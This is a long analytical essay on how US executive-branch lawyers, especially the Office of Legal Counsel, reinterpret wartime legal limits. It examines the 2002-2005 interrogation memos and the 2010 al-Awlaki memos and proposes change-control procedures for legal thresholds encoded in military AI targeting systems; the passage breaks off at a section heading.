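# Wartime legal reinterpretation and control over changes to the legal rules in military AI

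## Who interprets the law of war for US forces

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, is the set of international rules on how states and armed groups may fight. Many of its rules use general terms, so someone has to decide what they mean for a particular weapon, target or prisoner. For US forces, this is nearly always a lawyer in the executive branch, which the president heads. Since 2001, these lawyers have several times interpreted a limit more loosely during a conflict, often in secret. Military software, some of it AI, can now encode legal limits as thresholds or lists of permitted targets, which changes how a new interpretation of the law reaches the people who fight.

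In principle, a new interpretation of the law of war spreads slowly through US forces. In August 2020, Ney, then the Department of Defense's top lawyer, told the heads of the department's components that it had reissued its law of war directive, and attached a brief overview (*Reissuance and Implementation of DoD Directive 2311.01, DoD Law of War Program*, 2020). *Can We Do This?* (Maurer, 2026) explains that the directive calls for periodic training, qualified legal advisers and written instructions. Each of these steps involves people who may notice a legal mistake, ask about it, or refuse an order based on it. The steps give people a chance to object but don't guarantee that they will. People carried out the CIA's harsh interrogations after 2002, under legal opinions that the Justice Department later withdrew. If a legal limit is instead built into a targeting program, an engineer can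 change it once, and the update changes what every copy of the program permits. Officers in the field may see only that the system now recommends targets it used to reject.

### The rules themselves

The law of war comes partly from treaties, including the Hague Conventions of 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and partly from custom that states accept as binding. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* that Congress has also written much of it into US criminal law, through the military's criminal code and a federal war crimes statute. A soldier who acts on a bad reading of the law could therefore, in theory, be prosecuted.

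Three rules govern the choice of targets:

- **Distinction** limits attacks to combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Other civilians and their property are off limits as targets.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
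- **Precautions** are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon or giving a warning.

No treaty sets a numerical threshold for "excessive" or "feasible". Lawyers can disagree in good faith about what either word means, and a programmer who needs a number has to base it on someone's interpretation.

Rules of engagement are the orders that tell forces when, where and how they may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. In *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, published in Executive Functions, Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, writes that commanders fighting insurgents after 2001 adopted rules far stricter than the law required. A commander can therefore loosen rules of engagement considerably without anyone reinterpreting the law.

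### Three groups of lawyers

Judge advocates (JAGs) are uniformed lawyers. About 5,000 serve on active duty, roughly 0.4 percent of the force, at almost every level of command. A commander's senior lawyer, the staff judge advocate, explains which courses of action are lawful and, separately, which are prudent. Baker and colleagues quote the working rule as "JAGs advise; commanders decide", and add that the commander may choose only among lawful options and stays accountable whatever the lawyer said.

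The Judge Advocates General, who lead each service's legal corps, advise the civilian heads of the services and recruit and train military lawyers, but they do not advise commanders in the field on operations. Congress has barred all Department of Defense officers and employees from interfering with the independent legal advice of the Judge Advocates General and of the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The ban does not cover the president or the Justice Department, which are outside the Department of Defense.

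The department's General Counsel, a civilian appointed by the president, sits above the judge advocates. Under a Department of Defense (2013) directive, the General Counsel determines the department's position on specific legal problems and resolves internal disagreements about them. The office also coordinates on orders launching major operations and gives guidance on legal reviews of new weapons, including those with autonomous functions. A dispute about what an AI targeting system may lawfully recommend would probably go to the General Counsel.

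The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is in the Justice Department, outside the military. It has about two dozen lawyers, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump’s Power Grabs* (2026). They advise the president and the agencies on whether proposed actions are legal, especially new or contentious ones, and their advice prevails over that of the military's lawyers. When the top lawyer at US Southern Command reportedly raised concerns about the strikes on suspected drug boats that began in 2025, more senior officials, including some at OLC, overruled the objection.

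### Why an OLC opinion binds

Almost everyone in Washington, including courts, Congress and administrations of both parties, treats opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) as binding on the executive branch, but the legal basis for this is weaker than that agreement suggests. In *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, Clarke and Epps (2025) trace the practice back to the first attorneys general, whose powers OLC now exercises by delegation, and find that they wrote letters of advice that cabinet members were free to reject. In 1882 Attorney General Benjamin Brewster told President Arthur that such an opinion was "advisory only". In 1918, during the First World War, President Wilson ordered agencies to treat the attorney general's rulings as binding. In 1979 President Carter ordered that certain disputes between agencies go to the attorney general before anyone went to court.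 Neither order covers everything that OLC now decides. OLC itself concluded in *The Force and Effect of the Opinions of the Attorney General* (1974) that these opinions had only limited binding effect on agencies, and that the attorney general had only informal means of getting agencies to comply.

The armed forces are a partial exception. The US Code, as published on the government's GovInfo site, directs the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to send certain legal questions to the attorney general "for disposition", which sounds like a final ruling. But the provision covers questions that arise in administering those three departments, and combat orders take a different path, from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the regional and functional commands. Arguably, then, a question about targeting falls outside the statute, and only custom makes OLC's answer binding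 there too.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) can give controlling legal advice without writing a formal opinion. In *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), its acting head, David Barron, described the office's core function as giving "controlling advice" and noted that it often does so by e-mail or in conversation. Clarke and Epps contrast this with OLC's 2005 guidance, which claimed controlling force only for "opinions". Renan's *The Law Presidents Make* (2017) describes a wider shift from formal written opinions to informal exchanges among lawyers, policymakers and political leaders. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who later has to find out why a system's limits changed, because the legal advice authorizing the change may have been given by phone.

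OLC can withdraw its own opinions. Under Barron's memo, OLC lawyers are to give past opinions great weight but may reconsider them "in appropriate cases and through appropriate processes". The attorney general can also withdraw them, as William Barr did with a 2014 opinion on immigration enforcement, and the president can decline to follow one. Section 7 of President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14215 goes further. It forbids executive branch employees to advance, as the position of the United States, an interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's, unless one of them authorizes it. The Cipher Brief's *A Dangerous Precedent What Happens When Military Lawyers Go Silent* singles out that section as a concern for military lawyers, who owe their clients independent judgment. A judge advocate's confidential advice to a commander may not count as "the position of the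 United States", but an officer who gave contrary advice on that basis would run some risk.

### Why courts seldom rule

Courts sometimes strike down actions that OLC has approved, but they rarely rule on its opinions about the use of force abroad, because of three doctrines.

To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. People harmed by a secret program often cannot prove that it affected them, and someone who merely thinks a legal opinion is wrong has no such injury.

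A plaintiff with an obvious injury can still lose under the political question doctrine, which leaves some decisions to the elected branches. Members of the bin Ali Jaber family sued, alleging that a US drone strike in Yemen had killed two of their relatives in 2012. They asked for a declaration that the attack had violated international law. The D.C. Circuit (2017) had to accept their account as true at that stage, including the claim that the strike was a mistake, but it still dismissed the suit. It held, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that courts "cannot assess the merits of the President's decision to launch an attack". Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but wrote separately to ask, "if judges will not check this outsized power, then who will?" The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017, according to the American Society of International Law.

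Brown's opinion also raised doubts about the state secrets privilege, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which keeps a database of reparations cases. The privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security, and some cases cannot continue without that evidence.

Judges can still rule on wartime law. The Supreme Court ruled several times for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, who were alive, identifiable and in US custody. Targeting decisions are much harder for courts to review. Barron's memo acknowledges that on questions courts are unlikely to resolve, OLC's advice "may effectively be the final word".

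### Changes of text, interpretation and fact

Suppose a system advises officers on whether trucks along a certain road are lawful targets, and it starts approving fuel trucks that it rejected the day before. The officer sees the same result whether the law's text, its interpretation or only the facts have changed. The text may have changed because states amended a treaty or Congress passed a statute. The interpretation may have changed while the text stayed the same. For example, the treaty still permits attacks on "military objectives", but the General Counsel has decided that the term now covers fuel the enemy sells to pay its fighters. If only the facts have changed, an intelligence office may now be reporting that the trucks are supplying enemy vehicles.

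Anyone trying to control changes to the legal rules in military AI needs to distinguish new law, new interpretations and new facts. New treaties and statutes take a long time to make and are usually public, whereas a single office can issue a new interpretation in secret within days. New facts arrive constantly, and most of them should go straight into the system, because forces that could not update their intelligence would hit more of the wrong targets.

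Yet different facts can change a legal conclusion even when the law stays the same. James McPherson, a former Judge Advocate General of the Navy, said the evidence did not support the facts that officials cited to justify sending troops to Los Angeles in 2025. He said they had found those facts on social media and in podcasts (Defense One, 2025). If he was right, a lawyer who accepted the stated facts could honestly have reached the desired answer without reinterpreting the law.

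A single determination can also combine a factual claim with a legal interpretation. OLC's opinion on the boat strikes reportedly relied on President Trump's determination that the actions of drug cartels amount to an armed attack on the United States. That determination is partly about what the cartels do and partly about what "armed attack" means. If a determination like this entered a military AI system as data, it could loosen the legal limits the system applies, and a control that covers only the system's written rules would not detect the change.

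### The argument over executive interpretation

One argument for leaving these readings to the executive is speed. A commander with minutes to decide cannot brief a judge, and even OLC often works under severe time limits. Another is expertise, since judge advocates train in operational law and work beside the people who plan attacks, while most judges have never reviewed an attack. The president also answers to voters. Even Goldsmith, a sharp critic of current practice, accepts in Executive Functions that the Constitution gives the president the last word on the law within the executive branch. Clarke and Epps add that someone has to settle legal disputes between federal agencies, because it is hard to imagine the agencies suing one another over every one.

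OLC also has a reasonable defense of its secrecy. If it published everything, officials would stop asking for advice early, while a plan is still easy to drop. When OLC calls a plan illegal and the agency abandons it, the public usually hears nothing, so the known opinions may well make the office look more permissive than it is. But outsiders cannot check this. One count that Clarke and Epps cite found 39 percent of OLC opinions unpublished, and the office withholds opinions that would reveal classified information.

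Another objection is that officials choose the lawyers who advise them. The president appoints the attorney general, the head of OLC and the General Counsel. Early in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top judge advocates of the Army and Air Force, describing them as potential "roadblocks to orders". The ban on interfering with their advice did not prevent the firings. Because those officers do not advise on operations in the field, their removal probably affects individual strikes less than it affects whom the services train and promote, and other lawyers' willingness to speak up. Congress responded by requiring the secretary to give it a reason for such firings, a requirement Goldsmith calls very weak.

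Other signs are harder to interpret. Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, reported that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the Chairman's legal adviser, was leaving nearly a year before his term ended, but Widmar gave personal reasons. The government has also used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special prosecutors, according to Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*. That number equals about one in eight active-duty military lawyers, though some of the 600 may be reservists.

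The lack of an opposing party, who in court would look for weak steps in an argument, may be the hardest problem to fix. OLC tries to compensate by having a second senior lawyer review each draft opinion, requiring drafters to address reasonable counterarguments, and collecting a memorandum from each agency in a dispute. But agencies submit those memoranda only when they disagree. If the White House, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies all want the same answer, nobody has the job of arguing for a different one, and OLC does not ordinarily show its drafts to outsiders who might. The detailed review procedures apply to formal written opinions, so advice given by e-mail or in a meeting may get none of this scrutiny.

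## The interrogation memos of 2002 to 2005

OLC first put review procedures of this kind into a written guide in May 2005, about a year after newspapers obtained one of its opinions on torture. Its lawyers had written that opinion and several others after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to settle what US interrogators could legally do to prisoners. This secret reinterpretation of a wartime limit is unusually well documented, because the government has since released the main memos, the objections that military lawyers submitted at the time, and much of the ethics investigation that followed.

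In April 2002, the CIA asked OLC what the federal torture statute covered, because the United States had captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the agency described as one of al Qaeda's highest-ranking members (Margolis 2010, *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*). David Margolis was the senior Justice Department official who later decided the ethics case. The statute applies to people acting with official authority outside the United States and forbids acts "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in custody. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the victim dies. Congress did not define "severe". John Yoo, a deputy at OLC, drafted most of the office's answer, and Jay Bybee, its head, signed it on August 1, 2002.

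### How the August 2002 memo narrowed the statute

In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), Yoo and Bybee first had to decide how much pain is severe. They began with dictionaries, which describe severe pain as hard to endure. They then turned to federal health-benefits laws, which define a medical emergency as a condition with symptoms so acute, including "severe pain", that an ordinary person would expect serious harm without immediate treatment. They concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only at the level associated with "death, organ failure, or serious impairment of body functions".

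This inference doesn't follow from the health laws. In them, severe pain is a symptom that may point to a dangerous condition, but it isn't limited to cases where the danger is real. Someone with a kidney stone can be in severe pain while every organ keeps working. The memo also made the wording more extreme, turning the health laws' "serious dysfunction" of an organ and "serious jeopardy" to health into organ failure and death.

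For mental pain, the statute requires "prolonged mental harm" from one of four listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death. Yoo and Bybee read "prolonged" to mean something like months or even years.

Yoo and Bybee next argued that an interrogator commits torture only if causing severe pain is his "precise objective". In their view, an interrogator who is certain his methods will cause such pain, but whose aim is to get information, lacks the required intent. So does one who honestly but unreasonably believes that the pain will not be severe. They conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from knowledge. That warning mattered to anyone who expected to face a jury, but an agency running a secret program may not have given it much weight.

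They then argued that the statute would be unconstitutional if it applied to interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief, because Congress can no more regulate such interrogations than it can direct troops on a battlefield. But the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and rules concerning captures. They did not discuss *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War. Lawyers treat it as the leading case on conflicts between the president and Congress.

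Finally, Yoo and Bybee offered two defenses for anyone who was prosecuted anyway. The first was necessity, which excuses a crime that prevents a greater harm. The UN Convention Against Torture, which the statute implements, rules out any justification for torture, including war. Yoo and Bybee noted that Congress had not copied this clause into the statute, and inferred that it had left the defense available. The second was self-defense, which is harder to apply to a prisoner who is not attacking anyone. They cited "leading scholarly commentators" in support of applying it, but their footnote listed only a single article by a professor.

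The memo's arguments are alternatives, each meant to apply if the earlier ones failed, so an interrogator needed only one of them to hold. Yoo extended the result to international law in a letter he sent to the White House the same day (Office of Legal Counsel, 2002). The United States had ratified the convention with a statement defining torture in nearly the words of the statute, so Yoo concluded that methods lawful under the memo's reading of the statute were also lawful under the convention.

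### Ten techniques, then the whole military

OLC approved particular methods separately from the memo on the statute, in a classified companion, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2002), which Bybee also signed on August 1. It confirmed advice that OLC had given orally on July 24 and 26. The CIA proposed ten techniques: grabbing the prisoner's collar, pushing him into a flexible wall, holding his face, slapping it, confining him in a box, making him stand leaning on his fingertips, putting him in stress positions, depriving him of sleep for up to eleven days, putting an insect in the box with him, and waterboarding him, which produces the sensation of drowning.

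OLC agreed that the waterboard counted as a threat of imminent death, one of the statute's four causes of mental harm, but approved it because the CIA expected no *prolonged* harm. The evidence came mostly from SERE, a military course that trains US personnel to resist interrogation. Of 26,829 Air Force trainees from 1992 to 2001, only 0.14 percent were removed from the course for psychological reasons. But the official who reported on the Air Force course had no experience of the waterboard (the evidence on that came from the Navy), and trainees know that their interrogators are on their side. Even Margolis, who was fairly sympathetic to this memo, thought it gave the training too much weight.

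The approval did, however, rest on facts that the CIA had supplied about one man, Zubaydah, and OLC warned that its advice might not apply if those facts changed. One was that repetition would "not be substantial". CIA interrogators then waterboarded him at least 83 times that month, a figure OLC repeated in a memo of May 30, 2005. The condition was sensible, but OLC had no procedure for checking whether the CIA met it.

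In March 2003, Yoo extended this reasoning to the armed forces in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States* (2003), which he sent to the Pentagon's General Counsel, William Haynes. It repeated much of the 2002 memo nearly word for word. Opinio Juris' *The Use of Statutory Construction in Defining Torture* (2008) reproduces the health-benefits passage in what appears to be its 2003 form. Yoo added that general federal criminal laws, such as those against assault and maiming, do not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of enemy combatants, and that the president may override customary international law at his discretion. The 2003 memo covered a whole class of prisoners without naming any methods, whereas the earlier companion memo had covered ten methods for one prisoner.

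### The uniformed lawyers object

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already ordered a review on January 15, 2003, when he told Haynes to form a working group with experts from the services and the Joint Staff (Department of Defense, *Detainee Interrogations*, 2003). The argument inside the Pentagon had begun earlier. Mora (2004), then the Navy's general counsel, starts his chronology on December 17, 2002.

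The services' senior uniformed lawyers read the group's drafts and objected in writing between February 5 and March 13, 2003. Lederman (2005) reproduces their memos in *The JAG Memos on Military Interrogation and OLC's Legal Analysis*. Major General Jack Rives, the Air Force's deputy judge advocate general, warned that several techniques were on their face crimes under US law, that the proposed defenses might fail, and that a later administration might prosecute. Major General Thomas Romig of the Army doubted that any court would accept OLC's broad view of necessity. Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler of the Marine Corps noted that OLC "does not represent the services" and had not addressed the military's own criminal code.

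Not all of them rejected OLC's legal analysis. Rear Admiral Michael Lohr of the Navy accepted that the torture statute and the Geneva Conventions did not protect these prisoners, but asked whether Americans would think the policy right. By March 13, his office was challenging the legal analysis too. It wanted the group to delete a sentence about the president's power over interrogations, which it called "not true". It also reported that every service in the group considered one method, listed only as technique 36, to be torture under both US and international law.

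The services' objections could not change the legal analysis. On February 6 Rives wrote that OLC "speaks for the Executive Branch" and that its opinions "are to be followed", though he called several of them contentious. That left the services to argue about policy, risk and reputation, and to ask for warnings in the text. Yoo did not sign his memo to the Pentagon until March 14, the day after the Navy's last comments, so OLC could still have answered the objections before he signed it. But most of the services' memos were addressed to the Air Force's general counsel, who was collecting comments for the working group, rather than to OLC.

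The group's report borrowed heavily from the August 2002 memo, according to the advocacy organization Human Rights First, and became the legal framework for the interrogation policy that took effect at Guantánamo Bay on April 16, 2003. The objections may still have had some effect, since the final report listed 35 techniques and omitted number 36. The public learned of the dispute only in July 2005, when news organizations such as VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported on the declassified memos.

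### A correction that left the techniques in place

Jack Goldsmith took over OLC in October 2003. In December he told Haynes that the Pentagon should not rely on the March memo for any purpose, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Memorandum for William J. Haynes II* (2005). He did so because he had read the opinion and found it flawed, not because a leak forced him to, and this is the best evidence in this case that OLC can correct itself. But he made the correction in secret, and The Washington Times (2008) reported that the full memo first became public in April 2008. The August 2002 memo, which used much the same reasoning, stayed in force for six months after Goldsmith's advice to Haynes.

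The Wall Street Journal described the administration's position on June 7, 2004, and the Washington Post reported the next day that it had a leaked copy of the memo. The Justice Department announced the memo's withdrawal that month. On December 30, Daniel Levin, who became acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel after Goldsmith left, signed a public replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004).

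| Question | August 2002 | December 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical pain | Must match the pain of organ failure or death | Can be severe below that level |
| Mental harm | Must last, for example for months or years | Must last, but not necessarily for months |
| Intent | Severe pain must be the precise objective | No exact definition, and no repeat of the 2002 test |
| Commander in chief | Congress cannot restrict his interrogations | Discussion removed as unnecessary |
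| Necessity and self-defense | May excuse torture | Discussion removed as unnecessary |
| Techniques already approved | Lawful, under the companion memo | Earlier conclusions stand |

Levin dropped the claim about the commander in chief without saying it was wrong. His reason was that the president had ordered that no one engage in torture, so a later OLC could take up the claim again without contradicting Levin. The last row comes from a footnote, where Levin wrote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did "not believe that any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standards. CIA interrogators could therefore have carried on as before, although newspaper readers would have thought the law had tightened considerably.

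In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who ran OLC after Levin, supplied the detailed analysis. In two memos dated May 10, he approved the CIA's techniques, first individually and then in combination. In a third, dated May 30, he found that they did not breach the convention's separate ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Bradbury looked more closely than his predecessors. He noticed, for example, that in 2002 OLC had never considered how interrogators would keep a prisoner awake, but he approved those methods too.

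In December 2005, despite the White House's initial opposition, Congress enacted Senator John McCain's proposals to ban cruel treatment by any US personnel and to hold the military to the Army's published interrogation manual. CIA interrogators still did not have to follow the manual until January 22, 2009, when President Obama extended it to them by executive order. The order also told interrogators not to rely on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between September 11, 2001, and January 20, 2009, unless the attorney general gave further guidance. The order worked where the 2004 memo had not, because it covered every opinion from the period and replaced them with a specific set of permitted methods. OLC formally withdrew the companion memo and the three May 2005 memos in April 2009. Another president could have revoked the order, but in 2015 Congress wrote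 the limit to the Army manual into statute.

### Why reliance protects those who act

An OLC opinion is valuable to an agency partly as legal protection. The Justice Department's ethics investigators wrote that John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer who asked for the 2002 advice, "candidly admitted the agency was seeking maximum legal protection for its officers", according to a news story republished by Global Policy Forum. Rizzo objected to how the investigators characterized his remarks.

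The memos protected people who relied on them in three ways. When a crime requires specific intent, an honest belief that the act is lawful or harmless can defeat the charge, and a letter from the Justice Department is good evidence of such a belief. This is somewhat circular, because Yoo and Bybee advised that good faith was a defense, and their advice then served as evidence of good faith. Courts also recognize that due process generally bars the government from punishing someone for conduct that a responsible official had assured him was legal. Finally, the Justice Department wrote the opinions and would also have to bring any prosecution. In April 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said that the department would not charge people who had acted in good faith and within its legal guidance.

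The December 2005 law created a defense for US personnel who interrogated suspected foreign terrorists using practices that the government had officially authorized and determined to be lawful at the time. The defense applies if they did not know that the practices were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known either. Good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice is "an important factor" in that judgment, but not a decisive one. In 2006 Congress extended the defense to conduct since September 11, 2001.

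There is a good case for this protection. An interrogator can't be expected to know constitutional law better than the Justice Department, and if officials could go to prison for following its advice, they would stop asking for it. The protection does not cover someone who goes beyond what the lawyers approved, and it does not bind foreign courts, as Rives had warned in 2003. But it makes the quality of the opinion matter far more, because when the people who act can rely on the lawyers' approval, only the lawyers are left to hold responsible.

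### The ethics case and the authors' defense

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers, spent almost five years investigating the memos. In July 2009 it concluded that Yoo had intentionally violated his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. Margolis overruled both findings in January 2010. He found instead that the two men had shown "poor judgment", a lesser fault that the department does not refer to state bars for discipline. The department published the investigation in February.

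Margolis's main reason was fair notice. Under the investigators' rules, misconduct requires breach of a "known, unambiguous obligation". The investigators had drawn the duty they applied partly from OLC's best-practices guide of May 2005 and partly from principles that former OLC lawyers published in December 2004, neither of which existed when Yoo and Bybee wrote the memos. Margolis added that a guide to best practice is a poor measure of the minimum standard. Yoo and Bybee's defense seems right on this point, but it is a defense against punishment and leaves open whether their work was any good.

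Michael Mukasey, attorney general in 2008, and his deputy argued that it was unfair to judge in calm conditions what lawyers had written within a year of September 11, with few colleagues to consult and a real fear of another attack. This argument deserves some weight, but none of the lawyers involved told investigators that they had lacked time, and Yoo sent the Pentagon nearly the same text more than seven months after the first memos.

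A former colleague told investigators that Yoo had believed in broad presidential power all along and would have refused to write the opposite. Goldsmith, who withdrew the opinions, also thought Yoo had not believed he was violating the law. Margolis accepted that Yoo was sincere, but called the matter "a close question" and feared that ideology had clouded Yoo's judgment. He also credited Yoo with showing drafts to Patrick Philbin, a respected OLC colleague, and to Michael Chertoff, then head of the department's Criminal Division. If all this is true, it is a problem for anyone designing controls, because a rule against bad faith would have caught nobody here and review by able colleagues within the department did not stop the memo.

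Philbin explained that the CIA had asked for the exact legal line, with no safety margin. Margolis replied that an accurate account of the line would still have included how uncertain it was. He also argued that the broad memo's worst errors were unlikely to harm the client, because the actual techniques were approved on grounds that did not depend on the commander-in-chief claim or the defenses. That seems true of the CIA's ten techniques in 2002, but it is much less convincing after the same arguments had gone to the Pentagon, where Romig found them at the center of the draft.

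### What this case asks of a change procedure

The services put their dissent on the record, but it did little good because nobody had to answer it. A procedure for changing an encoded legal rule should attach each objection to the proposed change, send the objection to both the person who approves the change and the lawyers whose interpretation is in dispute, and require a written answer on the merits. "OLC has decided" would not be enough, because it cites OLC's authority without explaining why the objection is wrong. The law may still oblige everyone to follow OLC, but anyone who later reviews the change would at least know what the approver had been told.

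Outside readers also catch mistakes. The phrase about "leading scholarly commentators" passed from the 2002 memo into the working group's draft, and Lederman's collection includes the Navy's correction that there was "only one article written by one person". The Navy's lawyers had security clearances, so this kind of review does not require publication. But the reader, like the people who approve the change, has to come from outside the group that wants it. The best-practices guide is weak on this point. Bradbury, who wrote it, told the ethics investigators that it was not rigid and that very sensitive classified programs might need exceptions. A bad opinion can last longest in those programs, so secrecy should limit which outside readers see a change, without removing the requirement to have one.

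Withdrawal is probably the hardest of these to get right. When OLC replaced its definition of torture, it dealt with every approval that might have rested on the old one in a single footnote. If a military system's threshold depends on a legal interpretation, withdrawing that interpretation should produce a list of every threshold, target list and trained behavior that relied on it, and someone should have to justify each one again or remove it. That list is only possible if engineers recorded which interpretation each rule relied on when they built it in. Someone must also decide what the system may do during the review, because a permission that stays active until it is reviewed can outlast its legal basis by years, as the CIA's techniques did.

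## The memo authorizing the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki

On September 30, 2011, CIA drones killed Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen. He was an American citizen and preacher, born in New Mexico, who had joined al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), al Qaeda's Yemeni branch. According to *How a US citizen came to be in America’s cross hairs*, a March 2013 New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, this was apparently the first time since the Civil War that the US government had deliberately killed a citizen as a wartime enemy without a trial.

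OLC had approved the killing in two secret memos in 2010. David Barron, its acting head, worked on them with Martin Lederman and signed both. Both men knew what had gone wrong with the interrogation memos. Lederman had published the military lawyers' objections to those memos in 2005, and in 2008 he and Barron wrote a long attack on the theory that a president at war may disregard statutes. Barron signed the second memo on July 16, 2010, the day OLC issued its revised guide to best practices. The case is therefore a fair test of how good a secret opinion can be when careful lawyers write it.

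### The statute missing from the first memo

Until the end of 2009, US officials regarded al-Awlaki mainly as an inciter. On December 25, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, and by late January he was telling interrogators that al-Awlaki had been directly involved in the plot. The Office of Legal Counsel orally approved killing al-Awlaki and confirmed its approval on February 19 in *Lethal Operation Against Shaykh Anwar Aulaqi* (2010), a seven-page memo that covers only a CIA operation.

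In the released parts of the memo, Barron concluded that neither the executive order banning assassination nor al-Awlaki's constitutional rights as a citizen prevented the killing. He did not mention in those parts section 1119 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for an American to kill another American in a foreign country. The government has blacked out much of the memo, and he may have discussed the statute there, but his conclusion lists only the assassination ban and the Constitution.

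On April 8, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in Opinio Juris' *Let's Call Killing al-Awlaki What It Is* (2010) that any legal analysis had to start with section 1119. Heller had learned of the plan to kill al-Awlaki from the press and could only presume that OLC had approved it. He added that if President Bush could not ignore the torture statute as commander in chief, President Obama could not ignore section 1119.

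Officials told the Times that Barron and Lederman had grown uneasy about gaps in their first memo, particularly after reading a legal blog about section 1119. The reporters did not name the blog. emptywheel's *The NYT Grants David Barron and Marty Lederman a Mulligan* concludes that it was almost certainly Heller's post, since hardly anyone else had written about the statute. Heller said he was less sure in a comment under Opinio Juris' *The Lord Works in Mysterious Ways* (2013). The memos fit the officials' account, because the July memo's legal analysis opens with section 1119, which does not appear in the visible part of the February memo. The account is probably true, but the only direct evidence for it comes from anonymous officials, who may have wanted the lawyers to look conscientious.

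Commenters on Heller's April post had already outlined a reply to him. One pointed out that murder means an "unlawful" killing, so a lawful killing would not count. Another cited *United States v. White*, a case about a woman accused of killing her two-year-old son in Okinawa. Barron's July memo relied on both points, though he could easily have found them himself, since few courts have interpreted the statute. If the blog did prompt the second memo, outside criticism improved OLC's reasoning without changing its conclusion, and that was possible only because the plan had leaked.

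### How Barron answered the statute

The government still withholds the first eleven pages of the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010), which set out the facts. The legal argument begins on page 12. Section 1119 takes its punishments from the ordinary federal murder and manslaughter statutes, which define both crimes as "unlawful" killing. Barron also read those definitions into section 1119, following *White* and a later appeals court decision. On that reading, an American who kills another American abroad violates section 1119 only if the killing is unlawful.

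Barron then turned to an old justification, "public authority". An official who acts under proper legal authority does not commit a crime by doing what would be criminal for anyone else, so an executioner who carries out a death sentence is not a murderer. This exception does not appear in the text of section 1119. Barron conceded that courts had seldom analyzed it in cases about officials and that Congress can write criminal laws that bind the government, so he had to determine what Congress had intended. Congress passed section 1119 in 1994, after someone murdered an American teacher in South Korea and the suspect, also an American, returned to the United States, where prosecutors had no jurisdiction. Barron concluded that Congress had wanted to close that gap and had not meant to restrict military or CIA operations. This account of the statute's purpose is reasonable, but if Congress never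 thought about such operations, it did not decide to permit them either.

Barron argued that section 1119 did not cover this killing, a more modest claim than Yoo's 2002 argument that Congress had no power to restrict the president. He also cited *Youngstown*, which Yoo had left out. Congress could overturn Barron's reading by amending section 1119, whereas under Yoo's theory no amendment would have bound the president.

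A public authority exception requires a source of authority. For the military, Barron found one in the September 2001 law that lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the organizations responsible for the September 11 attacks. He wrote that a decision-maker could reasonably conclude that AQAP was part of al Qaeda or an associated force fighting alongside it, although the 2001 law does not mention associated forces. To address al-Awlaki's citizenship, Barron cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Supreme Court held that the same law allowed the military to detain a US citizen who had fought for the Taliban in Afghanistan. He reasoned that killing enemy fighters is as ordinary a part of war as detaining them, but acknowledged that no precedent directly settled the question.

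The killing also had to comply with the law of armed conflict. Yemen was far from the main fighting, and some scholars argued that the war with al Qaeda could not extend to countries where violence was less intense. Barron described their view but rejected it, reasoning that an organized enemy can move its base from one country to another. He accepted the Department of Defense's assurances that it would try to minimize civilian casualties, that the officer launching the weapon would have to abort a disproportionate strike, and that US forces would accept al-Awlaki's surrender if he offered it.

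Barron's discussion of the CIA is shorter and heavily redacted. He saw no sign that Congress had meant to forbid the agency a "virtually identical attack". Heller argued in Opinio Juris' *Why the “Public Authority” Defense Does Not Work for the CIA* (2013) that the exception does not cover the agency. The blog emptywheel added that US law bars the president from authorizing covert action that violates any statute. If Barron was right about section 1119, there was no violation, so that point adds little. Heller's objection is harder to judge because the government has withheld much of what Barron wrote about the CIA's authority. Barron's argument is easiest to follow for the military, which did not carry out the strike.

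### "Imminent" threats and infeasible capture

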